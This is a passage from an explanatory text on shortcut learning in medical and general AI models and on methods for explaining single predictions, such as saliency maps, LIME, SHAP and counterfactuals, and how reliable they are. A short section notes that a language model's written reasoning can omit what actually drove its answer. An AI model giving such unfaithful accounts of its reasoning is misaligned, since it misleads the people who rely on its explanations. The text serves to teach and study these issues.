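The more strongly an image's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the hospitals that supplied its training images, and the worse it did in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison, where the hospitals also differed in their patients and in how they labelled pneumonia. However, the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Networks trained at a single source also generalized better than the combined one. They did clearly worse at the other large source than at their own, but not in Indiana.

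A model can rely on shortcuts even if it is used only in the hospital that supplied its training data. At Mount Sinai, a network could always tell whether an image came from the wards or the emergency department. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use an image's origin to help predict the disease. Testing at other hospitals can also miss a shortcut. Doctors treat pneumothorax with a chest tube, so a model might learn to detect the tube instead of the condition. It could then pass tests at many hospitals and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

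### Newer medical models

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH X-rays. One had the same design as Zech and colleagues' network, and the other was a vision transformer, a newer type. They tested both networks on images from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

The older design still ranked patients fairly well at Stanford, where its AUC was 0.824, compared with 0.857 at the NIH for the same eight findings. In Hanoi its AUC was higher than at the NIH, possibly because the labels there were more accurate. But a hospital also needs a cut-off, and the cut-offs chosen at the NIH often failed elsewhere. At the NIH, the older design detected 42% of patients with fluid in the lungs. At Stanford it detected one of 121 such patients, and the vision transformer detected none. This can happen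 if scores are generally lower at the new hospital, so that ill patients still score higher than healthy ones but almost nobody reaches the old cut-off.

Using a different model design does not seem to help much. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven designs on each of four large X-ray collections, and the resulting models did substantially worse on collections they had not been trained on. A separate model almost always identified which collection an image came from.

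The problem also affects foundation models, which are large networks that engineers train on huge datasets and then adapt to particular tasks. Pathology laboratories stain tissue differently and use different scanners, which leaves a recognisable trace of the hospital in their images. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that compares how strongly biology and this trace shape a model's internal description of a tissue image. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models Kömen and colleagues tested scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that none was fully robust. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a model that classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because the sample came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy ones.

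Engineers can reduce this dependence. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that additional training raised the score of every model tested, in many cases to around 0.9. But a model with a high average score can still do badly on some samples. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (2026) measured robustness sample by sample in 20 models and found that every model had samples where traces of the hospital influenced it more than the biology did.

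### The strongest general models

The best general-purpose models of 2026 rarely fail simple tasks, but they still share this weakness to some extent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and each group tests one skill with different names, layouts or details.

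The five best models, from OpenAI and Google, got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, their average success rate was 86%. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 93.4% on a single try to 73.7% on this stricter test.

Some of this drop comes from requiring all 16 answers to be right. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). If a model instead got each question either always right or always wrong, the figure would be 89% (0.97⁴). The actual figure of 86% is much closer to 89%, so the best models' errors are mostly tied to particular questions.

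It is hard to predict which questions a model will fail. When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a group of four, it usually failed only one. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. The models failed that question in 78 of 108 attempts and failed the other three a total of 11 times.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Another 8% resembled shortcuts, in which the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and ignored a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. These percentages are approximate because another AI model sorted the errors.

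The test exaggerates how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. People answered one question from each group and got 90.8% right, less than the best models did on a single try. They did not attempt the variants or repeat their answers, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

Other benchmarks can make models look more capable than they are. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a group of openly available models multiple-choice questions about medical images. The models averaged 62.6% with the image and 54.0% without it. In 306 questions, the correct option was longer or more specific than the others. When the team removed this clue, accuracy on those questions fell by 6.6 percentage points. The models may well use the images too, but their scores don't show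 how much.

Even apparent robustness can come from a shortcut. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted the nouns from language-comprehension questions and gave the questions to eight large language models. On newly written questions, which could not have been memorised, the models handled the missing nouns better when the questions imitated the style of a familiar benchmark, apparently because they had picked up on cues in the benchmark's wording.

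### What accidents and attacks have in common

An attack and a move to a different hospital can expose the same weakness in a model. Geirhos and colleagues regard the invisible patterns that many adversarial examples exploit as shortcuts, like the grass behind a cow. An attacker calculates an input on which the pattern misleads the model. In ordinary use such inputs occur by chance, so a given input is less likely to fail, but nobody has to intend the failure or have access to the model.

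In both cases, average accuracy does not show which predictions are unsound. The mark-reading model gives all 500 marked scans in hospital A the same score, so a doctor who knows it is 95% accurate cannot tell which 25 of those patients are healthy. Most real models give more varied scores, which help a little. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the positive findings from Chapagai and colleagues' older network were wrong. Among the half with scores furthest above the cut-off, 42.1% were still wrong.

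A correct prediction can also be unsound. The model is right about 475 ill patients in hospital A only because of the scanner staff chose for them. Its accuracy there would be the same if it had examined their lungs.

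## How a single prediction is explained

An explanation of a single prediction should show whether the model in hospital A labelled a patient "ill" because of her lungs or because of the mark in the corner of her scan. Several methods can produce such an explanation, and they cover different aspects of the prediction.

### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually did, and convincing if the reader finds it plausible. Suppose the model used only the mark in the corner of the scan, but the doctor sees a copy with the lungs highlighted. She would probably find this explanation convincing, although it is unfaithful. Highlighting the corner would look absurd to her, but it would be faithful and far more useful, because it would expose the shortcut.

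Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, note that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful to a model unless it describes the whole model. They settle for local fidelity, meaning the explanation matches the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one in question.

Nobody can judge faithfulness just by reading an explanation. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), by a researcher at the credit company Credit Karma, points out that the correct attribution is unknown for real data, so an expert's approval does not show that an explanation is right. Gilpin and colleagues relay a warning that people prefer simple descriptions, so developers who rely on their ratings may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. Researchers therefore also test explanations by experiment, for instance by removing the supposedly important parts of an input and checking whether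 the prediction changes.

### Gradients and heat maps

The simplest method for images uses much the same calculation as the fast gradient sign method. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate a network's score S for a class with a linear function that holds near one particular image I₀:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

A saliency map shows which pixels in an image would affect a class's score most if they changed slightly. To make one, the computer runs the image through the network, picks a class (usually the predicted one) and works backwards through the layers to find the gradient of that class's score with respect to each pixel. It then shades each pixel by the size of its gradient.

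However, a pixel can contribute to the score even when a small change to it would leave the score the same. Suppose the score equals the value of a feature x until x = 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the map leaves the feature blank even though it produced the whole score. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) uses the term "saturation" for this flattening.

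Integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with saturation by starting from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and changing it gradually into the real one:

attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight path from x′ to x.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and x changes by 2, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the full score. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and for the baseline. They also depend on which baseline is chosen. If the baseline is black, any black pixel in the image gets an attribution of zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0. Air looks black on an X-ray, so the map could leave out the trapped air that reveals a pneumothorax.

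Another approach is to cover part of the image, run the model again and record how far the score falls, as *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) does. Repeating this across the image produces a heat map. The map is easy to understand, but it can miss evidence that appears in several places. For example, Zech and colleagues' network for recognising hospitals could identify an NIH X-ray from most single regions, so covering one region would probably have changed the score little.

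Grad-CAM produces similar maps far more cheaply. It works on convolutional networks, a common type of image model whose layers contain grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last set of these grids, A¹, A², and so on, and calculate

αₖ = average over all cells of ∂S/∂Aᵏ

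heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

The weight αₖ measures how much the class score depends on pattern k. The method adds up the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the image. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, it highlights the cat for the class "cat" and the dog for the class "dog", whereas several older pixel-level methods produce nearly identical maps for both. The map is coarse because the grid in two widely used networks has only 14 by 14 cells. Setting negative values to zero also removes any evidence against the class.

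All of these maps show where the evidence is, but not how the model used it. If a map highlights a traffic light, the model may have relied on the red lamp, the pole, or the fact that traffic lights usually stand at junctions.

### Concepts inside the network

A concept-level explanation tries to fill this gap by naming patterns that the network has learned, such as "car ahead". Recent research on driving uses sparse autoencoders for this. At any given layer, a network describes the scene as a list of numbers x, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers train a small extra network to rewrite x as another list z, usually a longer one, in which most entries are zero, and then to rebuild x from it. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the training goal, which is to minimise

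‖x − Dz‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps the number of active entries small. Researchers then look at the scenes that activate an entry most strongly, name the entry, and change its value to see whether the model's output changes.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, found a group of entries that respond to a car ahead. These entries affected the model's collision scores, as they should, but also its score for obeying traffic lights, probably because a car close in front often means a junction is near. A heat map could hardly have revealed this shortcut. But the names given to entries are people's interpretations, and not every entry has a clear meaning. An entry's effect on behaviour can also be unreliable. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, identified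 entries that responded when they edited a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian into a scene. Adjusting these entries directly changed braking in the expected direction only 61% of the time.

### LIME: a simple model of one neighbourhood

Gradients and sparse autoencoders require access to the inside of the network. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only the model's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues designed it to imitate any model near one input with a much simpler model, whose weights then serve as the explanation. It works like this for a text or an image:

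1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of copies with random parts removed. In an image, a removed patch turns grey.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the scores, using no more than a few parts, for instance ten.

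In the last step, the computer looks for the linear model g with the smallest weighted error,

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here f is the black box, D is the distance between a copy z and the original x, and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% test accuracy. For one message, the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned to use such words as a shortcut, which was not apparent from its test accuracy.

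LIME can describe only what its parts and its linear model can express. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their brownish tint, no single patch is responsible, so a list of patches can't explain the label. The width of the neighbourhood can also change the explanation. Suppose a lender's model gives every applicant who earns under £30,000 a score of 0.2 and everyone else 0.8. For an applicant on £34,000, a neighbourhood of £32,000 to £36,000 makes income look irrelevant, while one of £20,000 to £48,000 makes it look decisive. LIME's random sampling also makes its results uncertain, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty. However, LIME can measure how closely the simple model matches the black box on the sampled copies, so users can see when the fit is poor.

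### Shapley values: dividing up a score

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, gives each part of the input a share of the prediction. It borrows a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the total. Since this change depends on who joined earlier, Shapley averaged the credit over every possible order. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the entries on a form as the members and the model's score as the earnings.

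For example, a woman who earns £34,000 and owes £20,000 applies to a lender whose model uses only income and debt. The average score is 0.50. Her expected score would be 0.60 based on her income alone and 0.30 based on her debt alone. Using both, the model gives her 0.35. The lender refuses her because its cut-off is 0.45.

| Order | Credit to income | Credit to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.35 − 0.60 = −0.25 |
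| Debt first | 0.35 − 0.30 = +0.05 | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.075 | −0.225 |

The two values add up to −0.15, the difference between her score and the average. Her debt lowered the score a lot, and her income raised it a little.

With n entries, the Shapley value of entry i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of other entries, |S| is the number of entries in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only those entries are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the entries in S come before i.

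A form with 20 entries has about a million such sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. One version, Kernel SHAP, does this with the same kind of regression as LIME but weights the copies differently. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions. The values must add up to the prediction, be zero for absent entries, and never fall for an entry when a change to the model increases that entry's contribution or leaves it the same.

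An average can still hide how entries interact. The applicant's income adds 0.10 to her score on its own but only 0.05 once her debt is known, and the average of 0.075 shows neither figure. The −0.225 for her debt also doesn't predict how much her score would rise if she had less debt. Adding 0.225 back to her score gives 0.575, but applicants with her income score 0.60 on average.

### What SHAP compares with, and how it fills the gaps

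Shapley values depend on the comparison group, or baseline, so the same entry can have different values that are all correct. For example, a simpler model might add 0.01 to its prediction for every £1,000 of income. For linear models like this one, if entries are filled in independently of each other, the Shapley value is the weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's entry and the baseline average. If the baseline is all applicants, who earn £30,000 on average, an income of £34,000 gets +0.04, which counts in the applicant's favour. If the baseline is only people the lender approved, who earn £40,000 on average, the same income gets −0.06, which counts against her.

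SHAP also needs a score for an application with missing entries, which most models can't produce. The software therefore fills the gaps with values from other applicants and averages the resulting scores. These values commonly come either only from applicants who match the known entries (the conditional approach) or from any applicant, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic (the interventional approach).

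Suppose a model uses only income, and half of all applicants have high incomes and own their homes, while the other half have low incomes and rent. The model gives high earners 0.80 and low earners 0.40, so the average is 0.60. A home-owner with a high income gets these Shapley values:

| How the gaps are filled | Income | Home ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Interventional | +0.20 | 0 |

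The conditional version gives home ownership half of the credit because it indicates her income, even though the model never uses home ownership. The interventional version gives it no credit, but requires the model to score home-owners with low incomes, none of whom appear in this data.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the question. They recommend the interventional version for a refused applicant, who wants to know what this particular model did. They tested both versions on a model of loan defaults by replacing up to ten of each applicant's entries with average values, starting with the entries each version ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model that ranking starts with the entries whose replacement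 changes the output most. The conditional version can be better for studying the world itself, such as finding which genes affect a drug's success. It can also reveal that a model indirectly relies on a characteristic the lender left out.

Conditional values are also harder to calculate. Few applicants have exactly the same income, so there may be nobody to average over. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that if every value in an input is unique, all entries get the same credit, whatever the model does. In a diabetes model that used only three of ten entries, the other seven also got some credit. Software can estimate the missing values from similar cases instead, but the result depends on how it defines "similar". People therefore need to know both the baseline and the filling rule to interpret a SHAP explanation.

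### Counterfactual explanations

The refused applicant may care less about how her score compares with the average than about what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling her exactly that. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have led to a different result, with everything else held constant. To find one, the computer searches for an input x′ that minimises

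λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The target score is y′, and d measures the distance from the real input x. The computer increases λ until the new score is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues measure distance as

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much entry k usually varies between people. This measure favours solutions that change only a few entries.

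Suppose the applicant would reach the cut-off of 0.45 either by earning £43,000, which is £9,000 more, or by owing £14,000, which is £6,000 less. The debt change is smaller in pounds. But if incomes typically vary by £10,000 and debts by £3,000, dividing each change by the typical variation gives a distance of 0.9 for income and 2 for debt. The nearest counterfactual is therefore "If you had earned £43,000, we would have approved your loan."

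Her income can count in her favour in the Shapley values, and her debt against her, even though the counterfactual is a higher income, because the two explanations concern different gaps. SHAP divides up the gap of 0.15 between her score and the average, while the counterfactual gives one way to close the gap of 0.10 between her score and the cut-off. She might find it easier to repay £6,000 than to get a £9,000 raise, so Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals.

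The counterfactual depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. When they did not adjust for how much each input varies, one counterfactual raised a student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends around 4. The search also gave race impossible values such as 0.3. After they restricted race to the two values in the data, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which showed that the model's predictions for these students depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged would not show that the predictions ignore race, because it reveals only some of the inputs that matter.

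A lender can easily check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed application. But the counterfactual is faithful only in a narrow sense, since it describes one change that would change the decision, not how the model reached its score. It may not hold after the lender updates the model. An applicant who gets a higher salary by taking a new job could also change other entries, such as time with the current employer.

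For images, the same search produces adversarial examples. The smallest change that switches a classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon" is a counterfactual, but it explains nothing to people because they can't see it. Wachter and colleagues therefore think counterfactuals need further research before they can reliably explain image classifiers.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Another lender might use a scorecard that starts every applicant at 50 points, adds 10 for an income above £30,000, subtracts 25 for debts above £15,000 and approves anyone with at least 45. The same woman gets 50 + 10 − 25 = 35 points, so the lender refuses her. She can check the sum herself and see that reducing her debts to £15,000 would bring her to 60. A small decision tree is just as easy to follow, because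 each prediction comes from one path of yes-or-no questions.

The calculation is faithful by definition, but it is useful only if a person can follow it. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no user can make sense of hundreds or thousands of contributing entries, even if every weight is visible. A linear model that reads digits from 784 pixels is mathematically simple, but its weights mean little to most people. Transparent rules can also be unsound. A scorecard can contain a shortcut, although someone who knows the subject has a good chance of spotting it.

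Burkart and Huber distinguish interpretable models from surrogates, simple models that imitate a black box. If the lender makes its decisions with the scorecard, the scorecard shows the real reason for the refusal. If the lender uses a neural network and fits a scorecard to the network's outputs, the scorecard may give a different reason, or even a different decision. Gilpin and colleagues describe decision trees that closely match the network they imitate, but such trees can grow so large that they are hard to understand.

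### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can explain a prediction in ordinary sentences and answer follow-up questions. Gagvani and colleagues mention several driving systems that describe the scene or their reasoning in words. In one arrangement, a separate language model receives the input and the finished prediction and writes a justification. In another, a single model writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer. Either way, the text comes from the same procedure, which repeatedly picks a likely next word from

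P(next word | input, words so far).

Written reasons can mention things that a heat map cannot show, such as a rule of the road or a comparison with an earlier scan. But the text need not match the calculation behind the prediction. If a separate language model writes the explanation, it may not have access to that calculation. Even a model that writes its reasoning first can base its answer on something it does not mention. According to Gagvani and colleagues, the driving system Hint-AD is designed to narrow this gap by aligning its text with the driving network's internal description of the scene.

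The most direct way to check a text explanation is to change whatever it cites and run the model again. If a car supposedly stopped for a pedestrian, it should drive on when the pedestrian is edited out of the picture, provided nothing else requires it to stop. This check matters because the medical models that Wang and colleagues tested got more than half of the questions right on average even with the images removed. A model of this kind could therefore describe a shadow on a scan in detail without having used the scan to choose its answer.

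## How reliable the explanations are

Explanations can be brittle too. Some heat maps hardly change when researchers randomize the weights of the network they are supposed to explain, and others change completely after a change to the image too small for anyone to see.

### Does the heat map depend on the model?

A heat map can explain a network only if it depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by destroying what a network had learned and redrawing its maps. They replaced the weights of a classifier trained on ImageNet with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back to the input.

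Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the trained weights were replaced with random ones, as they should. But guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the layers, produced much the same map either way. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. In hospital A, such a map could not show whether the network had used the lungs or the mark, because it would look much the same for a network that had learned neither.

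With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative attributions lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture several stages later. This happens because black pixels get an attribution of zero when the baseline is black, so an object on a black background keeps its outline even when the gradients are random.

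The team also trained networks on handwritten digits with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but could only guess on new digits, and guided backpropagation still marked most of each digit as evidence. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model, produced pictures that closely resembled some of the maps. A map that neatly outlines an object may therefore show only where the object is.

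Guided backpropagation may not deserve such a harsh verdict. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested it on images that each contained a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network and produced a visibly different map for a network with random weights, so it passed. The paper still accepts that a useful map has to depend on the model. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes changes to two methods that had failed. The changes remove much of the outline that those methods still drew when the weights were random.

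The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the check a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. Passing it is not sufficient, because plain gradients pass but still assign no importance to a saturated feature, even when that feature produced the whole score.

### Small changes that move the explanation

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and tried to alter the explanation for each without changing the label. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They succeeded in altering explanations from gradient maps, integrated gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT, though integrated gradients were the hardest to alter. In one case the network still labelled a picture "trailer truck", but the map now highlighted a cloud above the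 truck. The network's confidence hardly changed in these tests, so users could not have told from the prediction that the explanation had been altered.

Random changes of the same size also altered the maps. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. But the maps mostly kept their overall shape, so it is safer to read them as broad regions than pixel by pixel.

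Explanations based on training examples can also shift. Using 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers, the team tested a method that finds the training images with the most influence on a prediction. After a calculated change to each photograph, on average only two of the five most influential images remained in the top five. Someone with a motive can exploit such weaknesses by making an input, or even a model, that misleads an explanation tool.

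Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the problem to the network rather than the explanation methods. A gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one exact image, both before and after the change, but that sensitivity differs sharply between two images that look identical. A linear model cannot have this problem because its gradient consists of its weights and is the same for every image.

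The team also found that the change that most affects the explanation usually points in a very different direction from the change that most affects the prediction. A network can therefore have stable predictions and unstable explanations.

### Robust networks have more readable gradients

If the network causes poor explanations, a better network should give better ones, and there is good evidence that it does. The gradient map of an ordinary network usually looks like noise. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) shows that the maps of robust networks contain structures from the image, such as the outline of a dog. This seems to hold for robust networks generally, whether or not their robustness comes from adversarial training.

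A linear model shows why. Suppose its score is w · x and it changes its prediction when the score crosses zero. The smallest change that flips the prediction, measured by the ℓ₂ norm, is

|w · x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the image x and the weights w. For a given image, this distance is greatest when the weights line up with the image. The weights are also the gradient, so the map of a very robust model has to resemble the picture. Networks are only roughly linear, and the link is looser for them.

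The result also fits the argument of Ilyas and colleagues. A network that has learned not to rely on patterns people cannot see has to rely more on those they can, so a faithful map of the network makes more sense to them.

Adversarial training also makes gradient maps harder to disturb, according to *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024). But it barely changed how well the maps matched where people look. For a set of bird photographs, the overlap between the most important 5% of pixels and recordings of people's gaze was 33.4% without adversarial training and between 31.8% and 34.2% with it.

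### Different explanations for the same case

Researchers often compare two feature attributions by their rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the features in the same order of importance, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that when six methods were compared on four tasks, the median correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It also cites a proof that no attribution method can have all of a short list of reasonable properties, so some disagreement is unavoidable. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because methods that use different baselines measure different things.

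Changing the model can change the explanation even if the explanation method and the prediction stay the same. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained five kinds of model on 24 datasets from fields such as healthcare, finance and criminal justice. Four of them combine many decision trees, and the fifth, logistic regression, is linear. Their average accuracy ranged from 79.2% for logistic regression to 82.7% for XGBoost, one of the tree models. The study compared the models' SHAP values in pairs, using only the test cases on which all five made the same prediction, about 68% of the total.

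In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons the rank correlation was below 0.5, and in 18.0% it was below 0.3. Two tree models had an average correlation of 0.676, while a tree model and logistic regression had 0.415. The differences were not confined to minor entries, as 76.8% of pairs disagreed about at least one of the three most important. A further comparison included neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share of pairs below 0.5 |
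|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana attributes the gap between linear and tree models to interactions. If education raises income mainly for people with long experience, a tree model can learn that combination, but a linear model gives each entry a fixed weight, whatever the other entries are.

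The choice of model can determine whether a sensitive characteristic appears in the explanation. In a census dataset used to predict income, the top factors were typically marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might flag only the logistic regression, even where both models made the same prediction. For defendants whom both models rated as likely to reoffend, the main factor was earlier convictions for XGBoost and age for logistic regression.

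Two explanations of the same prediction can differ without either being wrong. Suppose every applicant with a high income owns a home and nobody else does. A model that uses only income and a model that uses only home ownership could then make the same prediction for everyone, but faithful explanations of them would differ. A refused applicant can learn how her lender's model reached its prediction, but another model might have reached the same one for a different reason.

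The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The study used one program to calculate SHAP values for the trees and another for logistic regression, and the two programs may fill in missing entries differently. When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison with LIME on five datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.261 to 0.078, perhaps because LIME fits a linear model.

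In a controlled test on 20 datasets, XGBoost and logistic regression were trained on the same cases, and the correlation between their explanations was below 0.5 in 61.9% of comparisons. Explanations from two XGBoost models with different random seeds agreed perfectly, but this is weak evidence because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so a new seed should reproduce the same model.

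Thackshanaramana suggests training several models and averaging the rank correlations between their explanations of a case. When the average over four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. Low agreement is a useful warning sign, but models can also agree on an unsound explanation. Five models trained in hospital A could agree perfectly because they all rely on the scanner mark.

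### Measuring faithfulness

Researchers who use artificial data know which entries matter, so they can check explanations against the right answer. Katakam built three such datasets with 20 entries per case, of which five or six affected the label and the rest were noise. Katakam then trained a neural network on each dataset and used five attribution methods to explain its correct predictions. The table shows the share of the relevant entries that each method ranked at the top. Picking at random would find 25% of them in the first two datasets and 30% in the third.

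| Method | Linear data | Curved relationships | Interacting entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 89.5% | 51.4% | 52.1% |
| LIME | 91.5% | 42.3% | 36.7% |
| SHAP | 80.1% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.5% | 44.1% | 46.3% |
| Gradient times input | 64.3% | 44.0% | 46.7% |

No method came first on all three. LIME, which fits a linear model, did best on linear data and worst on the other two datasets. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, filters out directions in which the network's score rarely varies. It did best on the other two measures, rank correlation and the share of credit wrongly given to noise, but still gave about 40% of the credit to noise when the entries interacted.

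Some of these errors may come from the networks themselves. On the two harder datasets, the networks got every training case right, including those with randomly altered labels, so they had probably memorised some of the noise. A faithful explanation would then include the noise entries, which the benchmark would count as a mistake.

With real data, anyone who can run the model can measure faithfulness by deletion instead, replacing the entries that an explanation ranks highest, one after another, to see how quickly the score falls. Suppose a model gives a borrower a default risk of 0.80. Explanation A ranks missed payments first, then debt, then income. Explanation B ranks income first, then missed payments, then debt. Replacing these entries with average values might give:

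| Entries replaced | Risk, in A's order | Risk, in B's order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Two | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Three | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Over the three replacements, the risk averages 0.38 in A's order and 0.50 in B's. By this measure, A's ranking is more faithful, because it put the entries that most affected the model's prediction first.

Deletion can be unreliable too, because it may produce an input unlike anything in the training data, such as an application with average debt and an unusual income, or a photograph with a grey patch. The score may then fall because the input is strange, even if the deleted part was unimportant.

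A stricter test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", avoids this problem. The researcher averages the attributions over many cases into one ranking, replaces the top entries with their average values throughout the data, trains a new network and measures how much accuracy drops. Katakam did this in steps, up to half of the entries, on the census data and on a set of credit-card defaults. Depending on the attribution method, average accuracy across these steps was between 78.8% and 80.1% on the census data and between 74.9% and 76.7% on the credit data. Integrated gradients did best on the census data and LIME on the credit data, both by small margins.

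The credit result provides little evidence about the methods. The original network was right 77.4% of the time, but about 78% of the customers in that dataset did not default, so predicting that nobody will default is just as accurate and the network had hardly any accuracy to lose. ROAR also tests the general ranking rather than the explanation of any one case, and it does so by training a different network from the one being explained. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that evaluations on the same benchmarks disagree about which method is most faithful. A lender or hospital would do better to run a deletion test on its own model than to pick a method by its reputation.

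### Written reasons

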